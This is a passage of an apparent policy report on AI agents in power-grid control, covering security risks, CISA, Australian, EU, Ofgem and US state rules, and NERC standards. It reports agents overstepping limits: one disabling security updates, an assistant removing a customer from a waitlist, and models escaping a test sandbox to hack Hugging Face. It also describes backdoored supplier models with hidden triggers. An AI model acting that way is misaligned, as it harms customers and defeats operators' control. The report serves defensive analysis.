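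The difference between a tool that advises and an agent that acts is especially large when credentials are stolen. An advisory tool's login lets a thief read whatever the tool can read, which may help in planning an attack, but not open a breaker. With an acting agent's login, the thief can send commands directly, without having to fool the model. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that this bypasses the safeguards on the agent's behavior and can leave a log that looks legitimate. The important limits therefore have to apply to every command from the account, whoever or whatever sends it. Operators' accounts carry a similar risk today, and they probably have wider permissions than a careful utility would give an agent, but the agent adds another login to protect.

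A compromised supplier could affect many utilities at once. In another of NERC's hypothetical cases, an attacker hides malicious code in a signed update to energy management software. The AI equivalent might be a model that behaves normally until it receives a particular phrase or pattern of measurements. Acceptance tests would probably miss this, because the testers wouldn't know what would trigger it. If ten control rooms used the model for advice, an operator in each might notice that something was wrong. If the model acted alone, the utilities would depend on the limits on its accounts and on checks that the supplier couldn't alter. An attacker may also publish a malicious tool for agents under a name similar to that of a legitimate tool.

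An agent can also take unauthorized actions without an attacker's involvement. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's running time and disables security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a real but minor case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports a much more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to help them complete the test.

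OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity abilities, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent that dispatches power plants would exceed its authority. It is better evidence that a restricted network may not contain a capable agent. A utility that describes its AI as advisory should therefore check that the AI cannot reach the controls, either directly or through another computer.

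### What official guidance recommends

The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, including SCADA.

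The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies define safety as preventing physical harm to people or property. Confirming that a line is dead before a repair crew touches it is clearly a safety decision, while shifting 20 megawatts between two plants usually isn't. Load shedding is harder to classify, because the customers who lose power may include someone on a home ventilator. The guidance therefore doesn't exclude every AI agent from grid control, but it is a strong argument against giving agents wide powers.

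CISA advises companies to "limit" AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a prohibition. The agencies urge caution because a problem may grow before operators notice it, and they recommend safety thresholds and points where a person can intervene. They also recommend considering whether established technology would be enough, as automatic switching of reactors might have been in Spain. They want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, much like the warning Alrich expects from a supplier that can't fix a fault.

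The Australian-led guidance of May 2026 is stricter, advising organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that operates transmission breakers. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote mainly about ordinary IT and refer readers to the CISA document for governance of AI in operational technology. They also recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval, which is hard to reconcile with restricting agents to low-risk tasks. The guidance is good evidence of what security agencies now consider prudent, but it doesn't assess the grid in detail.

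Like NERC's white paper, both documents are only advice.

### AI in NERC's security plans

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) reviews whether the CIP standards protect the grid against new and growing risks. NERC named AI as one of the subjects to evaluate. For the review, it asked the industry in July 2025 to rank 34 security risks by likelihood and possible effect on reliability. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a set of slides from a NERC manager, lists 21 of them in order. Supply chain attacks rank first, ransomware and other malware second, insider threats third, and attacks on AI tools 18th.

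The changes to the standards that Buchanan presented in July 2026 include nothing specific to AI. The near-term recommendations are to require multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, study encryption for control traffic on public networks, and raise the priority of the cloud standards project. Later work would assess basic security practices and the smaller solar, wind and battery plants that NERC has recently begun to register. The roadmap also lists subjects to keep monitoring, such as large electricity users and electric vehicle chargers, but AI isn't among them.

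The ranking shows at most that respondents had more pressing worries in mid-2025, and even that is uncertain. NERC received 88 responses. Even if each came from a different registered entity, they would represent fewer than 5 percent of the more than 1,800 entities. In 43 of the responses, people indicated fatigue with the number of risks. Buchanan calls the results "tightly coupled", which presumably means that many risks received similar scores. If so, a few more responses could have moved AI several places in either direction. NERC also dropped about a dozen other risks that it judged clearly lower, so 18th place is not as low as it sounds.

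The ranking shows much less about AI agents that take control actions. NERC described the AI risk to respondents as an attacker poisoning a model's training data. Its example was a voltage system that keeps switching transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power. The description didn't cover hostile instructions, or an agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. Respondents worried about a stolen agent login or a tampered update might have counted these under phishing, which ranked fourth, or supply chain attacks.

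Respondents were also ranking risks to the grid as it was, when AI agents that took control actions were at most rare. A low rank can't show how dangerous such agents would be if regulators allowed them and many utilities adopted them. The method NERC then used to score the risks has a similar limitation, because one of its criteria gives the lowest score to a risk with no known precedent. That makes sense when deciding what to fix first, but it favors familiar dangers over new ones. NERC says its scores are better treated as rough categories than as precise rankings.

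NERC's recommended changes would reduce some of the risks of using AI agents, even though none of them mentions AI. A utility that can't keep an accurate inventory of its computers or protect its remote logins isn't ready to secure an agent that can open breakers.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

A read-only connection, such as the one-way link described earlier, gives the most protection. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access into it. The AI can still give bad advice, and the data can still be stolen. Stolen data can help an attacker choose a target, and network diagrams and equipment settings stay useful for years.

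A utility that lets an agent control equipment gives up the protection of a read-only connection, but it can still limit what the agent sends back. In the invented overload, the return path might carry only one number, the size of the shift between plants A and B, and a separate program could reject anything above 200 megawatts. An attacker who controlled the agent could still send a harmful number within that range, but couldn't use the path to open a breaker or install software.

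Narrow permissions limit the damage a compromised agent can do, provided they stay narrow. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gives an agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews that access only when the agent starts work. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool gains all the agent's powers. The agencies recommend checking permission at every action and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. Even perfect enforcement would not stop an agent from using a permitted action harmfully, such as by lowering a plant's output at the worst possible time.

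An independent interlock is a separate device or program that blocks a command when conditions make it unsafe. For example, it might block a command to open a breaker if the remaining lines couldn't carry the load. Like the checking programs described earlier, it needs its own measurements. It also needs its own administrator password, so that someone who steals one password can't change both the agent and the interlock. Even a well-separated interlock only blocks commands under conditions that its designers anticipated.

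Rate limits restrict how quickly an agent can make changes, which gives people a chance to notice an attack. They work less well when several companies depend on the same supplier. Suppose ten utilities each allow an agent to lower power plant output by up to 200 megawatts an hour. An attacker who reached all ten agents through the supplier could remove 2,000 megawatts almost at once, more than any single US nuclear reactor produces, without any agent exceeding its limit. A reliability coordinator could set a combined limit for the region, but it would need to know which utilities used the same model. Tight limits also make an agent less useful in an emergency. An agent with a 200-megawatt limit couldn't have shed the 1,500 megawatts of load that might have stopped the 2003 blackout.

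If the agent fails or the utility stops trusting it, CISA recommends returning to conventional automation or manual control, which requires operators who have kept in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of attacks that overload an agent with work until it exhausts its computing resources. If a utility had come to depend on its agent during storms, an attacker could also do harm just by making the agent unavailable during one.

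Switching off an agent may not be enough to make the grid safe. Suppose the agent starts the 200-megawatt shift and someone stops it at minute 4. If it has already sent the plants their final targets, the plants will keep adjusting after it is off. If it sends the change in small steps, the shift stops at 100 megawatts, and the line still carries 1,120 − (100 × 0.6) = 1,060 megawatts, which is above its normal rating. The utility has to decide in advance whether to hold, finish or reverse a half-completed action, and the software that does this must work without the agent. The utility also has to disable the agent's account, because a thief with its credentials could still use them after the agent is off.

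### Whether AI attackers make AI defenders necessary

Security can also be a reason to use more AI. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and carry them out at scale. If an attack can spread through a network faster than people can investigate it, a utility that requires a person to approve every defensive step may respond too late.

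The Hugging Face incident supports the first part of this argument. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts helped detect the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the attacker had done. This shows that AI can help people detect and understand a fast attack, but it is weaker evidence for letting AI respond alone. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomous response to cyber activity in energy systems among the laboratory's research projects.

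Delaying such tools could also do harm. In one of NERC's hypothetical cases, a utility cancels a cloud security service while waiting for guidance on the CIP standards, and an intruder then remains undetected in a large company's networks for more than 200 days.

A defensive AI agent might block a suspicious connection, disable an account or disconnect an infected office computer. It needs access to security tools for this, but not control of a breaker or an account that can change a power plant's output. A utility could therefore, without contradiction, let AI defend its office network by itself while allowing it only to give advice in the control room.

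The separation is less clear inside the control network. An agent that disconnects a SCADA server to stop malware could leave operators unable to see or control the grid, and one that disables a stolen account could lock out the operator who needs it. Such an agent could harm the grid within fifteen minutes without sending a command to a breaker, so the fifteen-minute test would probably cover it. An attacker might also trigger a false alarm to make the agent cut off the control room.

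A utility could let the agent act alone on connections that grid operation doesn't need and require a person's approval before the agent isolates anything that operators are using. For agents used in cyber defense, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends measures such as live monitoring, logs and a way to halt them. Approval might still take too long in a very fast attack. For such attacks, the utility could prepare a fixed response, such as cutting all outside connections but keeping the links between the control room and its substations. It could test beforehand that operators can run the grid that way.

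## What European, British and US state law requires

NERC's reliability standards don't mention AI, but the European Union's general AI law covers electricity supply. Britain's energy regulator has issued guidance on AI, and some US states have passed or debated laws on AI that controls critical infrastructure. These rules can also apply to local distribution lines, which mostly fall outside NERC's standards.

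### When the EU treats grid AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that count, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to read the list. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, three conditions must all hold:

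1. The provider, the company that supplies the AI, intends it as a safety component.
2. The intended use concerns the management and operation of electricity supply or another listed service.
3. A government has designated the deployer, the company using the AI, as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

Governments will almost certainly designate their national transmission operators but may leave out a small local distributor. The same agent could therefore be high-risk when a transmission operator uses it but not when a small distributor does.

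The first condition is the hardest to apply. The amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. According to the recitals to the European Union's 2026 amendments, a safety function means preventing or reducing such risks, and excludes AI meant solely to assist users or optimize performance. A program that only looked for cheaper generation would not be covered. An agent that relieves overloads probably is, because an overheated line can endanger people and property. The word "solely" suggests that an agent that did both would also be covered.

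An older recital complicates this by describing safety components in critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this covers an agent that a utility adds as a backstop against overloads, but perhaps not one that takes over ordinary dispatch, on which the grid depends every minute. That would be a strange result, and the Commission doesn't seem to read the recital so strictly. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, classifies AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a tool that analyzes traffic without triggering any changes. An agent that shifts generation is more like the AI that adjusts traffic lights.

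The examples for electricity mostly treat advice as low-risk. The European Commission puts a tool that warns the control center of a likely outage, so that an operator can switch loads, outside the high-risk category because it doesn't act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning is close to Alrich's defense of advisory AI and has the same weakness, which is that operators may act on bad advice.

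Two other examples conflict, and a tool that summarizes live alarms fits both. In the first, AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns is high-risk. In the second, AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not high-risk, because it only "enriches" the operator's decision.

The EU test can also produce a different result from the CIP standards' fifteen-minute test. In another example, an AI tool forecasts imbalances between supply and demand over 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but it doesn't classify the tool as high-risk because the link to potential harm is indirect. The same tool could be a protected system under the CIP standards if operators relied on it in real time.

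A supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules just by selling a general-purpose product. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the draft as covering providers of language models and agent platforms unless their documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A utility that turned a model with such an exclusion into an overload agent could become the provider under Article 25 of the Act. Dividing the job among several agents wouldn't avoid the rules either. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft extends the high-risk classification to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

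These guidelines could still change. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, two months before the amended definition became law, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), even the final version won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

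### Whether Article 14 requires approval

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
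- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve an action beforehand. Article 14 also requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that some autonomy is acceptable. It is much stricter about AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, and normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have written a similar rule for electricity but didn't.

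Article 14 therefore allows either human supervision or human approval. It probably doesn't allow a high-risk agent to act with nobody able to intervene. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to respond, or whether one operator may supervise ten agents at once.

Some people who work with grids read the duty more broadly. Picault and Goubet, who work for the French transmission operator RTE, write in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) that power grids must comply with the AI Act "and therefore human oversight", and that critical actions should require explicit human validation. They are developing agents that set up and run grid simulations, and in early tests an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis. A person would approve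 the agent's plan and check its results.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI, and a tool for planning studies probably isn't high-risk. Validation is a sensible design choice, but the Act doesn't require it for every critical action. Engineers who read the Act cautiously might still keep agents away from the controls, even if the law allowed them.

The Act requires less outside review than NERC does for a remedial action scheme. A provider of AI for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the agent before use. But the Act requires documented risk management, testing and automatic logs, and the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months. NERC's standards have no equivalent set of duties written for AI.

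### When the EU duties begin

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to AI in critical infrastructure from December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026. AI in regulated products such as lifts has until August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on whether technical standards are ready.

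A provider that follows an official harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but most of those standards are still missing. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A utility planning an agent now has no harmonized standard for human oversight.

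The amendments also leave unclear when the narrower definition of "safety component" will fully apply to the grid. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists part of the narrowing, a new Article 6(1a), as applying only from August 2028. The delay may affect only regulated products, the subject of Article 6(1). If it also affects the grid, a broader definition could apply there for the first eight months.

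Systems in service before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly later. A utility could install an agent in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties until it changed the design significantly. Replacing the language model looks like a significant change, so a utility that did this every six months would lose the exemption by about May 2028. A minor update from the same supplier is harder to classify. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but it isn't clear whether a state-owned transmission company counts as a public authority.

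### European rules for control rooms and their computers

The EU also has operating rules that resemble NERC's in its System Operation Guideline (Regulation 2017/1485), which is binding despite its name. The guideline requires transmission operators to keep the grid within its limits and to prepare and activate remedies, which may include shifting generation between plants. Like TOP-001, it places these duties on the company and doesn't say that a person must carry out each action.

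Its staffing rule is closer to PER-003. An employee in charge of real-time operation must be certified before working unsupervised in the control room, but the transmission operator certifies its own staff instead of relying on a common exam. An AI agent isn't an employee, so it couldn't fill the position. The rule doesn't clearly prevent a certified employee from supervising an agent that takes control actions.

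The EU's NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large electricity companies, including local distributors, to manage cybersecurity risks, control access and check their suppliers. A 2024 network code, Regulation 2024/1366, adds controls for companies and processes whose disruption could seriously affect cross-border electricity flows. The EU's cybersecurity rules have no fifteen-minute test, and the code's coverage depends first on how important a process is. The code could therefore cover an advisory AI that dispatchers depended on, even if bad advice took an hour to cause harm.

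The draft guidelines on the AI Act exclude AI that a company uses solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's example is a tool that monitors network traffic, alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that could disconnect a SCADA server to stop malware would also have a security purpose, but it wouldn't be independent of those systems. The Commission may not have had such an agent in mind when it wrote the exclusion.

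### Ofgem's guidance in Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Ofgem, its energy regulator, considers the existing laws, licenses and industry codes adequate for AI and supplements them with good-practice guidance. The latest version, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (May 13, 2026), asks companies to manage AI in proportion to its risks. Ofgem prefers this approach to detailed rules, which it says would have to cover every eventuality in a technology that changes quickly.

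This approach is compatible with autonomous action. Ofgem's definition of an AI agent includes software that sends instructions to physical equipment with little or no human oversight. Its examples of AI in physical systems include controlling batteries and triggering energy dispatch to keep the grid stable in response to a cyberattack. Ofgem warns that a badly designed system could shut down equipment and set off a cascade. It therefore suggests using safeguards that keep the equipment in a safe state, testing how well they work, and training operators to recognize a malfunction and intervene.

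Ofgem recommends human oversight from the earliest stage to control risk, but it doesn't require approval of each action. It also tells companies to consider whether their staff will trust the AI too much or too little, and whether they will lose skills. Both Ofgem and CISA advise companies to compare AI with traditional technology first.

Ofgem accepts much of Alrich's case about testing. It says that AI can't be fully tested or explained, and that measuring the uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible. Alrich concludes that AI should be kept away from the controls, but Ofgem expects much of the reliability to come from the surrounding system, which may include independent monitoring, conventional protection and people. The company must then decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

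This gives companies wide discretion, but they remain responsible for the results. Ofgem says that using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach of a license condition, and it can impose penalties of up to 10 percent of turnover. The guidance and the license conditions apply to local distribution companies too.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), a later set of findings from August, sounds more cautious. It advises companies to "use AI to inform decisions" while humans remain accountable for outcomes, and says they shouldn't rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. This advice is more about planning than real-time control, and a person can be accountable for an agent's actions without approving each one. SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026) reports that in June Ofgem asked companies how they check that their AI is safe and effective,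 partly to find out whether more guidance is necessary.

### US states

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets states protect the reliability of electric service within their borders as long as they don't contradict a reliability standard. A state could therefore regulate AI on high-voltage lines as well as local distribution lines. Montana has done so very lightly, and a stricter bill in California failed.

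Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies when AI controls critical infrastructure "in whole or in part". *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deployer must write the policy "after deploying the system", but the law sets no deadline. It also doesn't require a person to approve or watch the AI's actions.

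According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, Montana's original bill required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement, although it would have been more useful in an emergency than a policy document. The final law accepts any "plan prepared under federal requirements" as compliance. It doesn't say the plan must mention AI, so a utility might argue that its existing CIP plans are enough.

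California's SB 833 began as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure, but by July 2025 it would instead have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve each proposed plan or action before execution (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). The Senate had already passed the bill, but a committee held it on August 13, 2026, and the two-year session ended without its becoming law.

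Even if it had passed, SB 833 would have had limited effect on the grid because it covered only state agencies, not the private utilities that deliver most of California's electricity. An earlier version would also have required private companies to report serious AI failures, in some cases within four hours, but legislators dropped that requirement.

The approval rule also had a large exception. If the agency's own oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation, the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. Almost any approval requirement disrupts an AI meant to act alone, so an agency could have used the exception for the systems for which prior approval mattered most.

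### The overloaded line under each law

The table shows how these rules apply to the five designs for relieving the invented overload, assuming the company meets its other legal duties. The EU column covers a high-risk AI after the duties have begun to apply. The California column shows what would apply if SB 833 had passed and a state agency ran the line.

| Design | EU | Great Britain | Montana | California under SB 833 |
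|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI shows the change on a screen | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, probably without a policy | Lawful |
| Software makes the change on one click | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful with a policy | Lawful |
| Software makes the change after 10 minutes unless the operator refuses | Lawful if the operator can effectively refuse | Lawful if the company controls the risk | Lawful with a policy | Lawful only under the exception |
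| Software makes the change at once, and the operator may reverse it | Probably lawful | Lawful if the company controls the risk | Lawful with a policy | Lawful only under the exception |
| Software makes the change at once and only logs it | Probably unlawful | Not prohibited, but hard to justify | Lawful with a policy | Unlawful, because nobody monitors it in real time |

In the EU, the screen design may not be high-risk, since the operator decides and sends the command, though the conflicting examples of anomaly detection leave some doubt. If the operator instead approves the AI's proposal with one click, the provider might argue that the AI only assists the operator, but its purpose is still to protect an overloaded line and its output goes straight to the power plants. Treating the one-click design as high-risk would be safer. Approval would satisfy the part of Article 14 about overriding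 the AI, but the operator would still need enough information and training to notice a bad proposal.

The ten-minute delay is lawful in the EU only if the operator has a real chance to refuse, and an operator busy with a worse problem does not. A utility could have the software wait for approval whenever the operator hasn't acknowledged the proposal, but that design would be closer to one that requires human approval.

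Immediate action is easier to defend for a 200-megawatt shift, which an operator can reverse, than for load shedding. Article 14 requires the ability to reverse an AI's output only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so it doesn't clearly prohibit an agent from shedding load. When there is time, a regulator could reasonably expect the operator to have a chance to refuse the action first. The log-only design could still be lawful in the EU if the AI wasn't high-risk, for example because no government had designated the company as a critical entity.

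The results would be similar for a neighborhood line. Ofgem's guidance covers such a line, as does the AI Act if the distributor is a designated critical entity. Montana's requirement could apply if the equipment counted as critical infrastructure. SB 833 would not have covered a private distributor in California, whichever design it chose, so any limit on its agent would have to come from the state utility commission or another law.

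## Ways in which regulators could permit AI control

No North American reliability standard expressly permits or forbids control actions by an AI agent. A utility that wanted to use one on the bulk electric system would need a favorable reading of the current standards, a change to them, or a starting point where they don't apply. The table compares six routes. The times are rough estimates, and an order from FERC could shorten the routes that depend on a new standard.

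| Route | Who must act | Time | What it would permit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the present standards | NERC and the regional entities | Months | Uses the standards already allow, such as an agent on a utility's own servers | Can't change what a standard requires |
| Approval scheme by scheme | The reliability coordinator, plus NERC and FERC if the definition has to change | Up to four months per review, after years for any new definition | One agent, for a stated problem, within stated limits | Each new model needs another review |
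| Revision of CIP-004 | A NERC drafting team, industry voters, NERC's board and FERC | Probably 2030 or later | Accounts for agents on protected systems | Covers access, not how well the agent runs the grid |
| Objective-based CIP standards | The same bodies as for CIP-004 | Perhaps around 2030 | Agents in the cloud, with security controls that suit them | Companies and auditors may disagree about what is enough |
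| Supervised pilots | A utility and its reliability coordinator, plus NERC if a standard stands in the way | Months to prepare, a year or more to run | One agent at one site | Good results may not carry over to other grids |
| Local distribution first | A utility and its state commission | Varies by state | Agents on neighborhood lines | Weak evidence about transmission |

### Reading or revising the present standards

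Guidance would be the quickest route. NERC could explain how a utility should record an agent's model version, or who needs a background check when the agent runs on the utility's own servers. Guidance can't make a prohibited arrangement lawful, but it can matter because companies often avoid things the standards allow. For example, two revised standards have let them use BES Cyber System Information in cloud software since January 1, 2024, but Energy Central reported in July 2025 that few did so, probably because they were confused about how to comply. In Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, Alrich blames the lack of NERC guidance, although cost or general caution may also explain some of the reluctance.

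Guidance may still come last. For cloud services, Buchanan lists it as something NERC will write after the new standards are finished.

Regulators could approve agents one at a time, through a review like the one for remedial action schemes. An agent that watches a single line may already fit the definition of such a scheme, so a utility could seek approval for one now. NERC would have to widen the definition to cover agents with broader goals, or the most powerful ones could escape review. The main advantage of this approach is that someone outside the utility would study how an agent's mistakes could affect neighboring grids.

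Revising CIP-004 would take much longer and accomplish less than its supporters hope. A utility can already treat an agent as software on a protected server, and no access rule can ensure that the agent picks the right power plant. A modest revision could still be useful if it required every agent to have its own account, a named owner and a fixed model version.

### How long a new standard takes

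The virtualization standards are a discouraging example of how long revisions can take. NERC began that project in 2016, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) gives July 1, 2028 as the date the 11 revised standards take effect, about 12 years later. By comparison, NERC issued its proposal on data centers four months after FERC's order.

Draft reliability standards often fail their first votes. According to the draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), 82 percent of first ballots, 64 percent of second ballots and 59 percent of third ballots had failed so far in 2026. Before December 2022, 46 percent of third ballots failed. NERC's staff partly blame the number of urgent projects competing for the industry's attention. If the 2026 rates applied independently to each ballot on a standard for AI agents, the chance of failing all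 three would be 0.82 × 0.64 × 0.59, or about 31 percent.

NERC's plan for its standards work over the next three years lists AI tools, data centers and the cloud among the subjects that will take up most of that work. But the plan includes no project on AI that operates the grid, either among the nine that NERC wants to finish under its present process or among the 13 it would reconsider under a new one. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) announced two 60-day comment periods on the new process. That process should be fully in place in the second half of 2027, so anyone who requested an AI standard today might wait until a workshop in late 2027 to learn its priority, unless FERC intervened.

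### The proposed 100-series standards

The most developed proposal is Project 2023-09, which NERC started because of cloud services. According to NERC's *Standard Authorization Request* (2024), ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, requested the project in July 2023 with a committee of grid operators and the power producer EDF Renewables. Software suppliers were moving to the cloud, and some security tools that run on a utility's own computers were becoming less capable and more expensive. The CIP standards are built around individual devices, which made them hard to apply to cloud services.

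Folkerth (2026), a member of the drafting team, writes in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that from January to August 2025 the team tried to fit the cloud into the existing standards and put the remaining issues in a new one, CIP-016. This required too many changes, so the team decided to leave the existing standards mostly alone and write a second set beside them. CIP-102 would correspond to CIP-002, CIP-103 to CIP-003, and so on, and CIP-116 would cover problems specific to the cloud. About 85 companies responded to a white paper on the idea, mostly favorably, but many didn't want to keep two sets of standards forever and asked for a plan to retire the old one.

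The 100-series would state security goals and let each company decide how to meet them. CIP-004 now gives a company 24 hours to remove remote access after a termination. A goal-based requirement might instead require only that the company authorize, control and monitor access. The company would explain its method in a system security plan, which a senior manager or delegate would approve at least every 15 calendar months. Auditors would check whether the company had carried out the plan.

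For each system without a cloud component, a company could stay under the existing standards or move to the 100-series. Any system with a cloud component would have to use the 100-series. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a white paper from a compliance training company, gives the example of a utility that keeps its energy management system under the existing standards and puts a cloud-hosted database of past measurements under the new ones.

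None of these standards is in force. NERC took informal comments on drafts of CIP-102, CIP-103, CIP-105 and CIP-113 from July 8 to August 21, 2026. The drafts cover which systems need protection, how companies manage security, how they protect the systems, and how they deal with suppliers. NERC expected the team to finish drafting by December 2026. Folkerth's March slides gave September as the target for a first ballot, but Alrich now expects none before early 2027. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the end of 2027 as the goal for completing the project.

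The published accounts give no sign that the drafts address AI. Neither HSI's summary of the July drafts nor Morgan Lewis's earlier analysis mentions it. Folkerth's slides mention AI only in a passage from NERC's security roadmap that lists it among the areas where cloud use is growing.

Alrich supports changing the rules for the cloud but has doubts about this project. In *What I am proposing for cloud "regulation"* (Energy Central, November 2025), he wrote that the team would probably never finish and proposed limited changes to existing requirements, which he thought could take effect by October 2028. More recently, he has worried that the team will hurry so much that the standards won't do much good.

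### What the new standards would change for an AI agent

The biggest change would be for an agent whose model runs in a supplier's cloud. A utility using such an agent would now struggle to produce evidence such as background checks for the supplier's staff. The Project 2023-09 team was asked to consider independent certifications, so a utility might eventually be able to rely on one instead of collecting every record itself. Morgan Lewis expects contracts to become more important, with terms on logs, audits, subcontractors and changes to the service. For an agent, those changes would include new model versions.

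Goals would also suit an agent better than rules written for employees. A security plan for the hypothetical overload agent could rely on safeguards such as the 200-megawatt limit and a checking program, so the utility wouldn't have to decide whether a language model can complete training on visitor control. But it is too early to be sure, because the four published drafts don't include the personnel security standard that would replace CIP-004 for these systems.

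If a company chooses standards system by system, HSI says it could sometimes justify putting closely connected components under different sets. But if the company ran an agent in the cloud under the 100-series and kept SCADA under the existing standards, the agent's commands would still have to enter SCADA's security perimeter, where CIP-005 applies. The company would have to satisfy both sets of standards at the connection or move SCADA to the 100-series too.

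Flexible goals could also lead to disputes at audits. A company might think a monthly review of the agent's log is enough, while an auditor expects live monitoring. FERC already wanted clear criteria for exceptions under the virtualization standards, and it might demand clear criteria for security plans too.

The fifteen-minute test would remain, in almost the same words, and would cover an agent that could open the wrong breaker wherever it ran.

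Above all, the 100-series wouldn't give an agent any operating authority. It covers cybersecurity, so even a perfect security plan could show only that the right agent sent the commands, not that the commands were good. The rules on certified operators, Operating Instructions and remedial action schemes would stay as they are, so a utility that complied with every 100-series standard would be no closer to replacing the operator on duty.

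### Pilots and local distribution

Regulators could let one utility try one agent in a supervised pilot for a fixed period, without deciding whether other utilities may do the same. If the pilot complied with the standards in force, nobody would have to change them first. Otherwise, the utility would need a waiver. Some companies that commented on the 100-series asked for field trials before final approval, and a trial of cloud software could include an agent.

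Small plants would be an easier place to start than a major control center because the CIP standards impose fewer requirements on low-impact systems. Those requirements will soon increase, however. T&D World reports that in March 2026 FERC approved CIP-003-11, which requires password protections for remote users of low-impact systems and intrusion detection.

The federal government is already paying for some preparatory work. On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy announced 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission, and POWER describes several that concern grid operation. One, led by Siemens Energy with the Orlando Utilities Commission and others, will develop AI that suggests ways to switch lines and relieve congestion. Operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it, although the project's title includes the words "Autonomous Topology Control". The first phase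 is meant only to produce a prototype and compare it with conventional methods.

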